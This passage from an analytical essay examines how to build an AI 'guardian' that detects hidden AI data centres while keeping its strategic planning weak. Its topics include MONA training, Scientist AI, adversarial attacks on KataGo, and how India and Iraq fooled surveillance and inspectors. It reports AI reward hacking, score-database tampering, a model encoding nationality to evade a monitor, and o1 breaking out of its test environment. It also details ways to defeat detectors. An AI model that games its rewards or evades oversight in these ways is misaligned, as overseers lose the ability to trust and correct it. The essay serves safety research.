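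Filtering out planning would probably also be easier to undo by retraining than filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the cost of good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, because the biology, chemistry and cyber materials behind their test cost over $200,000 to produce. Examples of planning are free, and ordinary text contains plenty of them. Retraining the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore their knowledge of dangerous biology, but even a routine update could start to restore a guardian's ability to plan.

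The most serious problem may be that a detector needs some understanding of plans. A hidden AI project is a plan, and its traces make sense only to somebody who can imagine why a company would buy transformers in one country and chillers in another. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a filtered guardian that had never learned planning might notice deliberate activity without understanding its purpose.

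The ceiling on S still allows human-level planning, which is probably enough to understand most human schemes. The developer therefore needs to stop planning ability from rising too far, which suggests focusing on the stage of training where models practise long tasks.

### Withholding the reward for long tasks

After pretraining, developers usually train a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that ordinary RL agents learn long-horizon strategies because training makes them value future rewards. If much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, a developer could limit a guardian's planning by training it on millions of short detection problems and never rewarding it for carrying out a long plan, without having to find all the planning in the pretraining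 data.

This is a good reply to the pessimism about filtering, but it depends on where planning skill comes from. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model its abilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training makes them usable. If they are right, a guardian trained without RL would still have the planning ability in its weights, and a modest amount of practice could bring it out.

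Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skills of one commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, and later left offensive tasks out of the training of another, Opus 5, which finds flaws far better than it exploits them. Planning is much harder to leave out than exploit-building. A developer can identify the exercises that teach a model to build exploits, but nearly every long task that customers pay for, such as writing software or preparing a report, gives it some practice at planning. A guardian developer would have to give up most of that training and the commercial value that goes with it.

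Another possibility is to keep the long tasks but shorten the reward. Farquhar and his colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its developers don't want. Ordinary RL looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the reward for the current step plus the expected value of everything that follows:

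r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[v(sᵢ₊₁)]

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action and v is the sum of later rewards. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The overseer must give this approval, r_A, without seeing how the action turned out. The model therefore still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

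As an example with invented numbers, suppose a guardian earns 1 point for a correct verdict on a site, and an immediate verdict is right 60% of the time. It loses 0.05 points if it requests power records, but its accuracy rises to 90%. It also loses 0.05 points if it alters the database that scores its verdicts, but every verdict then counts as correct. The overseer expects the records to be worth 0.80 points and sees no value in altering the database.

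| Action | Ordinary RL | Reward for the current step only | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict now | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Request power records first | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Alter the scoring database | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours tampering with the database. Rewarding the guardian only for its current step prevents this, but it also teaches the guardian never to investigate, because the benefits of investigating come later. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) also optimizes one step at a time, but it adds a reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later. The guardian therefore learns to request the records and leave the database alone.

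Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write trivially easy tests, which earned a high measured reward for poor programs. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. In the second, a model assessing loan applications learned under ordinary RL to encode the applicant's nationality so that a monitor wouldn't notice the model using it. In the third, a simple agent on a grid learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented all three behaviors, though the language-model tasks had only two steps each.

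None of these tests measured whether MONA makes a model worse at planning. Farquhar and colleagues say that models with short-sighted training can still behave coherently over long periods, just as a model trained only to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. MONA removes a reason to learn hidden long-term strategies, but it doesn't remove whatever planning ability the model learned earlier, and the model still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

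MONA is unusually well suited to a guardian that should detect threats well but plan weakly. A model trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, and it is part of why they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. For a guardian, it is close to the limit on planning that the design calls for, since training never rewards a plan for being too clever for the overseer to follow. The limit is only approximate, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. It would also rise if the developer used prediction markets or other AI systems to give the approval, as Farquhar and colleagues allow.

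A guardian would lose relatively little detection skill under the restriction. Most detection is a single step from evidence to verdict, and a developer can reward correct verdicts wherever the right answer is known. Only the choice of what to investigate next needs approval, and the overseer must give it without knowing whether the investigation succeeded. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on results, reward hacking could return. So a guardian couldn't learn from its successful investigations in the most obvious way, and its choice of leads might stay near the level of a good human detective.

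The relearning test that Lee and colleagues used could help show how much planning ability remains in a model trained this way. A developer would take a guardian trained without long-task RL, retrain a copy on long strategic tasks, and count the steps it needs to match a model that had the full training. If the copy caught up within a few dozen steps, the guardian already had the ability. If it needed nearly as much practice as the original training, that would be good evidence that planning comes mostly from long-task RL, and that a developer can keep planning weak by skipping it.

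## Whether a detector without planning of its own stays that way

Even if a developer manages to train a guardian that detects extremely well but plans poorly, its job may lead it to plan more, because the people it looks for are planning how to avoid it. Its operators could also build a planner around it without changing the model.

### Whether it takes a schemer to catch one

A builder who knows about the guardian will try to hide their project in a way that the guardian's past cases don't cover. To find it, the guardian has to predict what a clever builder would do, and the obvious way to do that is to work out the best way to hide a project. On this argument, a guardian that reliably catches very clever builders must contain a planner at least as clever as they are.

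Chess shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. Anyone who could always predict a grandmaster's next move could play as well as a grandmaster. A common way to catch players who secretly use a computer is to compare their moves with those of a chess program, which is a superhuman planner. But arbiters needed no skill at chess to catch a cheat who hid a phone in the toilet.

Hidden AI projects can leave evidence like the phone. Ten thousand H100s turn about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat however cleverly their owner bought them, so a guardian can look for the heat without knowing the plan. The chance that a project leaves some trace e is

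P(e | project) = Σ P(plan) × P(e | plan)

where the sum covers all the ways of hiding a project. If every plan leaves the trace, the total is close to 1 whichever plan builders prefer. If only some plans do, the guardian needs a rough idea of how common each plan is, but it doesn't have to find the best one.

The argument is stronger for small projects. A shipping container with a hundred chips inside looks much like an ordinary business from outside, so the guardian has to detect the project from the builder's choices, such as which front company buys the chips. A careful builder makes those choices with the guardian in mind.

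How much planning the guardian needs also depends on who is hiding. The human-level planning that the design allows should be enough against most people. But if an AI that plans better than people designed the concealment, the guardian must either plan better than people too or rely on traces that no plan can remove.

### Scientist AI

A guardian may not need to scheme in order to predict schemes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would understand agents without being one. One part, a world model, generates theories about what caused the data it has seen. The other, an inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It averages over the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. If two theories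 fit equally well and only one predicts harm, the estimate takes both into account.

For a guardian, X might be a warehouse's permits and power records, and Y the claim that the warehouse contains an undeclared cluster. The system would treat "the owner wrote that this is a cold store" as an observation and "this is a cold store" as something to infer, which is a distinction a verifier needs.

Bengio and his co-authors describe agency as resting on three pillars:

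- intelligence, which covers learning, memory and reasoning
- affordances, the range of actions open to a system
- goal-directedness, a drive towards some outcomes over others

Scientist AI's proponents argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances (the means to act) and goals to cause the loss of control they fear. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can only output probabilities, and is meant to have no goals. An uneven guardian instead limits part of the intelligence. A Scientist AI could understand strategy better than any human strategist and still fit the proposal, so it wouldn't satisfy the limit on strategic ability (S) unless its developers also narrowed its knowledge.

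Under their definition of a goal, a classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no preference between answers, but one that artificially counts errors in one class twice as heavily does. A guardian's developers may well want to count a missed project more heavily than a false alarm. They can keep this preference out of the model by training it to give accurate probabilities and letting people decide how high the probability must be before it raises an alarm.

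Bengio and colleagues also explain how agency could return, and suggest ways to prevent it:

| Route | How it works | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | A user keeps asking what an agent would do next to reach a goal, and other software carries out the answers | A second Scientist AI blocks answers it considers too dangerous |
| Self-fulfilling predictions | Several different predictions would each come true if announced, so the system can choose among them | Ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world |
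| Requests for plans | Picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward | The same two safeguards |
| Memory | Earlier answers and new observations go into the next question, which gives the system a lasting state | Start afresh for every question |
| Impossible questions | If the premise has zero probability, any answer satisfies the training objective | Reject the question |

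A guardian would run into some of these problems in its ordinary work. For example, it couldn't follow a site over several months if it started afresh for every question. Its predictions can also change the outcome, since a builder who learns that the guardian suspects a site may empty it. A forecast that the site will be empty next month could then come true because somebody leaked it.

Bengio and his co-authors require a guardrail, which checks another AI's actions before they take effect, to be at least as capable as that AI. An uneven guardian wouldn't meet this standard if it had to judge the plans of an AI with superhuman strategy, though it might still be able to find that AI's data centre.

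### LawZero's later results

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The Canadian and German governments have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to a LawZero press release (2026).

The main later result is a proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that under certain assumptions training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the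 training favours them.

Suppose a harmful scheme needs 20 false answers, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong in the way the scheme requires. Without coordination, all 20 would go wrong together only once in 10²⁰ cases. But real errors are rarely independent, and a blind spot in the training data could affect all 20 at once.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the predictor. The first omission is serious for a guardian, because false alarms are honest mistakes. The proof also assumes a process that separates facts from people's claims throughout the training data, but the paper gives only requirements for this process, not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions. It also describes agentic extensions as a current direction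 of LawZero's research, so the organisation expects to put its predictor inside agents.

LawZero researchers have also disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that this ability could help a model recognize when it is in training. If a guardian could do this, its behavior in training might be a poor guide to its behavior in use.

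### Tools, agents and where to look next

The idea of keeping an AI's intelligence while removing its agency predates Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the best one to the user, who can choose another.

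*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the result for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep calculating an action separate from carrying it out, so that even a very general AI could run as a tool and be far safer.

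Under these definitions, a tool can be an excellent planner, so in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky treats the proposal as a kind of planning oracle. An uneven guardian must meet a stricter standard, because it isn't supposed to be able to work out a superhuman strategy at all.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan it finds may be for its owner to use it as an agent. A guardian asked how to police the world's data centres might truthfully answer that people should give it more authority.

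The writer Gwern makes a broader, partly economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, so competitors will be tempted to remove the reviewer. Drexler (2019), by contrast, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow AI services can outcompete unified agents economically. A guardian's operators face less commercial pressure than a trading firm, but they may have only days to stop a project.

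Gwern's other argument, that agents are better even at pure inference, is more troubling for a detector. Gwern reasons that agents can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run. An agent can also imitate a tool by taking no outside actions, so in principle it should never do worse. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only after it started playing against itself.

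Choosing where to look can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a shipment of chips vanished from the legal supply chain somewhere along 1,000 successive handovers, and an audit of any handover shows whether the chips were still there. Auditing handovers in random order would typically take hundreds of audits to find where the chips vanished. An investigator who always audits the middle of the remaining stretch halves it each time and needs about 10 audits, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000.

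This investigator is choosing actions, but repeatedly halving a list is hardly strategy. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar approach to scientific research. Their system would suggest the experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty most, and people would carry them out. The expected information gain from an experiment is

H(theories) − E[H(theories | result)]

where H measures uncertainty and E is an average over the possible results. A guardian could rank its next inspections this way without planning beyond them.

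A guardian that looks only one step ahead works less well when somebody is trying to hide. A good detective may leave a suspect alone for months to find the supplier, and a guardian that always takes the most informative next step might never do this. It could also recommend something reckless because it would be informative, such as announcing a raid to see who moves equipment. Gwern is probably right that the best investigator would be an agent. To keep the guardian's planning limited, a developer has to accept weaker detection in long investigations and let people direct them.

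Training for better performance could also unintentionally restore a detector's agency. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. A detector is most at risk if its training rewards it for closing cases, because getting past obstacles often helps to close them.

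### What follows from having a world model

A detector that understands how builders behave and what traces they leave has a fairly good model of part of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent capable of a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

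The theorem assumes that an agent can pursue goals with up to n successive sub-goals. For each such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see how the agent chooses can then recover each transition probability with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together. Its choice shows which goal it has the better chance of achieving, and enough such choices can be used to estimate the probability of a transition. For a transition with a 50% chance and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the error in the estimate is at most 0.32 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, 0.10 for 101 and 0.03 for 1,001. An agent that can complete long plans must therefore know its environment well, even if it often fails.

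It doesn't follow that any system with a good world model is a general agent. A table listing every transition probability is a perfect world model under this definition, but it never chooses an action. To get a policy, someone has to add a goal and a way of searching for actions that achieve it. The search can be by far the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues note that the rules of Go fit on about a page of code, but no computer can play it perfectly.

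The theorem also implies that a system without an accurate world model can't be a general agent. But a detector needs that model for its work, so a developer can't limit the guardian's planning by withholding it, and has to withhold the goal and the search instead.

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. This supports training a guardian on short tasks, though it doesn't show that such a guardian would have no world model. Their proofs assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, whereas a guardian sees only part of it.

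### How a judge of plans becomes a planner

The simplest way to add the missing search is to generate many plans and keep the best. Suppose the operators ask an ordinary language model for n plans to shut down a hidden project. They then ask the guardian how likely each plan is to succeed, and choose the likeliest. The whole system has then produced a strategy, even though the guardian has only answered factual questions.

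The improvement is easy to calculate if the guardian ranks plans perfectly. Give each plan a percentile u between 0 and 1 among all the plans the language model might write. The chance that all n plans fall below u is uⁿ, so the expected percentile of the best one is

∫₀¹ u × nuⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

The best of 9 plans is on average at the 90th percentile, and the best of 99 is at the 99th. If the language model plans about as well as a skilled human, then with 99 plans to choose from, the system typically outputs a plan as good as one such a person would produce once in a hundred attempts.

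No guardian ranks plans perfectly, so the last column below assumes that plan quality and the guardian's scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5.

| Plans drawn | Expected percentile of the best, perfect judge | Standard deviations above average, perfect judge | Standard deviations above average, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91st | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.5 | 1.3 |
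| 1,000 | 99.9th | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Even a mediocre judge improves the plans noticeably. But it also tends to overrate the plan it selects, because a plan is more likely to be selected when its score is too high. Drawing more plans makes this error larger.

This method can only find plans that the language model might write anyway, and the model very rarely writes brilliant long plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It will write a correct plan about once in a million attempts. But if the guardian can tell after each step whether the plan is still on track, the operators need only two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all. A guardian that can judge unfinished plans is therefore much more useful to a planner than one that can only judge complete ones.

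This approach already works where candidates are easy to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Progress in biomedicine is harder because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Real tests of strategy are at least as slow, so the operators would have to rely on the guardian's predictions, and the accuracy of those predictions would limit how good the plans could be.

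Having the detector refuse questions about plans would help, but the operators could ask about parts of a plan instead. "Would this company notice if its supplier stopped delivering?" is a reasonable question for an investigator and also a step in judging a plan for sabotage. A stolen copy of the detector might not refuse any questions. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly describes today's language models as largely harmless themselves but an accelerant for later agents.

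### Harnesses and copies

A change of harness can matter as much as a change of model. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for the model on the same day: 62.7% with the standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context.

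GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that testing a model with one harness can greatly underestimate what it can do with another. If inspectors certified a guardian's planning as limited, the certificate would therefore lapse whenever the operators changed the harness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test strategy against hostile governments, so these scores don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would plan a campaign.

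Running more copies can also raise the system above the level of its model. Suppose each copy plans as well as a competent officer but thinks 50 times as fast, and the operators run 1,000 copies. If the copies can share 80% of the work and must do the rest in sequence, together they are

50 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 249

times as fast as the officer. A plan that would take the officer a year would take them about a day and a half. The numbers are invented, but teams of this size already exist: METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

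More planners don't automatically make better plans, however. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Copies of one model may do even worse than a crowd because they share the same blind spots. Their main advantage is that they can check more options before a deadline, which matters a great deal if the opponent is a human organisation that takes weeks to make a decision.

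Capping the agency of the whole deployment would therefore require limits on the number of copies, their speed and the messages they exchange. Inspectors can check these limits more easily than the absence of a skill, because they can measure computing power and network traffic. The limits would also slow detection, though a ban on messages would slow it less, since copies can check separate sites without consulting each other.

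### Why time horizons can't certify the ceiling

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then measures how often a model succeeds at them. It fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model doesn't have to work for that long itself.

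METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR has since estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

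"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so it can't show that a model stays under a ceiling on S. The tests lack tasks long enough for the strongest models, which are also the most likely to have the detection skill a guardian needs.

The choice of 50% also makes a large difference. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time at tasks of about 10 minutes, 80% of the time at 4-hour tasks, and 20% of the time at 64-hour tasks. If failure has no consequences, ten independent attempts at a 64-hour task give it an 89% chance of at least one success. A model can therefore still do harm through tasks longer than its horizon.

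Testers could build longer exercises with opponents who adapt, but they would need many of them. If a guardian fails all 20 of its planning exercises, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14. That bound holds only if the guardian was trying to succeed and had the best available harness.

Any result would also go out of date quickly if the operators kept upgrading the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every four months, or roughly eightfold growth in a year. Keeping the same model and harness would avoid this, but the guardian's detection would not improve while builders got better tools for hiding.

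### Watching people without modelling them

A guardian that predicts builders needs a model of how people think and behave. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that works without such models. They grant that this is difficult, partly because a system can learn about people indirectly.

Their main concern is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. If the AI has no model of people, the experts' approval is good independent evidence that the design works. But if the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that convinces experts even though it moves passengers poorly.

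They also worry that a detailed model of a person could contain reasoning towards goals, which would introduce an agent nobody intended. A detailed enough model might also have experiences that matter morally.

These arguments conflict with building a detector to watch people. To recognise a false declaration, the guardian has to learn how people lie and what inspectors tend to overlook. That knowledge would also help it mislead its overseers, and it would make its alarms harder to trust, because the guardian could present a weak case in the way investigators find most persuasive. Scientist AI reduces the incentive to do this, since its training never rewards an answer for being convincing, but the guardian would still have the knowledge.

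One compromise is to split the detector in two. One system would train only on physical data such as heat, power use and satellite images, and would learn almost nothing about people. The other would read emails, contracts and staff records, but its findings would count only as leads until physical evidence confirmed them. Investigators could then use the first system's findings as a fairly independent check on the second's.

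The split would work best for large sites, such as a cluster of 10,000 H100s, where the physical system has plenty to find. That system may have nothing to confirm when a project is only a hundred chips in a container. If an agreement's compute ceiling is low enough to forbid projects that small, the guardian will often have to rely only on its model of people.

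## How an adversary could exploit a narrow detector

A guardian's average accuracy poorly predicts how well it will do against people who study it, because they can find the cases it handles worst and hide their project there. Evidence from board games and two secret nuclear programmes suggests that this can work even for an adversary much less skilled than the defender. The best defence is to randomise inspections, which requires only a narrow kind of strategy but protects only the places that someone thought to list for inspection.

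### A superhuman player with a simple weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

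The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead, by luring it into ending the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's computing. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It also beats the unpatched version:

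| Positions KataGo examines before each move | Second attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (no looking ahead) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The Go program KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helps it resist an adversary, but even 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware, is not nearly enough.

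Amateurs easily beat both attackers at Go. An adversary that has practised against the guardian may therefore not need to be cleverer than it. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring trick from the game records, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's confidence during the games it loses is arguably more worrying than the losses themselves. For most of such a game, it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. A guardian that failed this way would clear a hidden site with great confidence, so its operators would have no reason to look again.

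### Repairs and new attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had made the first by adding hand-written examples of the ring trick to the program's training. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the flaw came from KataGo's type of network.

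All three repairs worked well against the original attacker, which won at most a few percent of its games. The researchers then trained new attackers. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
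| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| More examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, but in the first row, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, which nobody had seen it do before. The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it was attacking.

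Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an opponent who adapts. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. By analogy, a guardian's developers would have to spend most of their effort inventing new methods of concealment for it to learn from.

Later results haven't changed this picture much. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the combined network, and the pure transformer had also done well until someone trained a new attacker against it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) covers a different attack, in which an adversary removes some of a game-playing program's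 options at important moments, and the programs didn't recover with more training. A builder who persuades a utility to stop sharing its meter readings would be attacking a guardian in a similar way. Language models have the same general problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports progress from training models against automated attackers, but also reports that robustness "remains far from solved."

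### Whether a builder could practise

The best reply to the Go results is that the attackers had an unrealistic amount of practice. They could start a new game after every loss, but a builder may go to prison if the first site is discovered. If each trial site has a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of completing ten trials unnoticed is about 0.1%. A guardian whose weights and verdicts stay secret should therefore be much harder to exploit than a program anyone can download.

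A builder could instead practise on a home-made detector trained on similar satellite images. The Go results suggest that tricks a program learns against one opponent work poorly against others. Without further training, the ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people who understood the trick used it to beat both programs and several others.

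Secrecy about how the guardian works also makes it harder for states to trust it. A state that submits to the guardian's inspections will want to know how it reaches its verdicts and might reasonably ask to test it, but those tests would also show the state where it could avoid detection.

Human common sense is another possible safeguard, since even a novice can learn to defend against the ring. A person checking KataGo's games would notice the ring once somebody had described it. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before then, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw in that time.

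### Shared blind spots

Repeated checks don't help with a project in a blind spot, as in the earlier example of a sensor that can't see one project in ten. If a project falls into a blind spot with probability b, and each of T checks otherwise catches it with probability q, the chance of missing it is

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ᵀ

With b = 5%, q = 50% and six monthly checks, this is 6.5%, compared with 1.6% if there were no blind spot.

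A second guardian helps much only if it has different blind spots. If one guardian checking for a year misses a project 6.5% of the time, three with unrelated blind spots would all miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.065³). Three copies of the same model would all miss it 5% of the time, hardly better than one copy.

Guardians bought from different companies may still share blind spots. The ring trick works on Go programs from several developers, and the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to an attacker that had never played it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, the training method these programs share. Guardians built on different companies' language models would also have a lot in common, including much of their training text. The split suggested earlier, between a system that reads documents and one that receives only physical data, is more likely to produce different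 blind spots.

The formula also assumes that projects fall into blind spots by chance. If there is a 30% chance that a builder knows where the blind spot is, the chance of a miss rises to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.065 ≈ 35%

Against a builder who certainly knows, it is 100%, however small the blind spot is.

### How India hid a nuclear test

On 11 and 13 May 1998, India tested five nuclear devices at Pokhran, a desert site that American satellites had been photographing for years. US intelligence gave no warning, although satellites had detected earlier preparations there in December 1995 and October 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998). India didn't test on either occasion. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe the 1995 photographs as "clear as mud."

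By 1998 the Indian army's engineers had learned from these episodes. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001) describes their methods:

- They did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking spot by dawn, so that it seemed never to have moved.
- They shaped piles of sand like the dunes that the wind forms in the area.
- They covered cables carefully and put the native plants back on top.

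The planners also thought about how people's behaviour would look. They couldn't test before 26 April, partly because the head of India's atomic energy commission would have missed preparations for his daughter's wedding, and his absence might have revealed the plan. Even the defence minister didn't know about the tests.

According to Geospatial World, a trade publication, the satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours, and Indian scientists knew the schedule. The EurAsian Times describes activity at Chandipur, a missile range on the other side of the country, as a deception that drew satellite surveillance away from Pokhran. The Chandipur account is less well documented than the work at Pokhran.

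India's concealment wasn't perfect. Nuclear Weapon Archive says that one American analyst apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the first tests, and was waiting for a colleague to review his findings when India announced the tests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA*, an official inquiry led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had more satellite data than they could handle. The inquiry also found that analysts and policymakers had assumed India wouldn't test, although its new government had promised to deploy nuclear weapons.

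A guardian would have helped greatly with the first problem, because it could examine every image as soon as it arrived. It might have done no better with the second. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) suggests that India's earlier retreats from testing may have helped convince analysts that no test was coming. A model trained on the same history would have learned that preparations at Pokhran do not lead to a test. A patient adversary could create this pattern deliberately by preparing for a test, letting satellites photograph the preparations, and then stopping.

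After the 1995 alarm, American officials reportedly used the satellite evidence to press India not to test, which showed India what the satellites could see. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a New York Times report that the US may have helped India hide its activity. A guardian's operators would likewise risk revealing what it can detect every time they acted on an alarm, because the accused would want to see the evidence.

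### How Iraq avoided its inspectors

Iraq deceived inspectors who were already inside the country. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main research centre, and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other Tuwaitha buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. It also built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where buried cables brought power from a substation several kilometres away.

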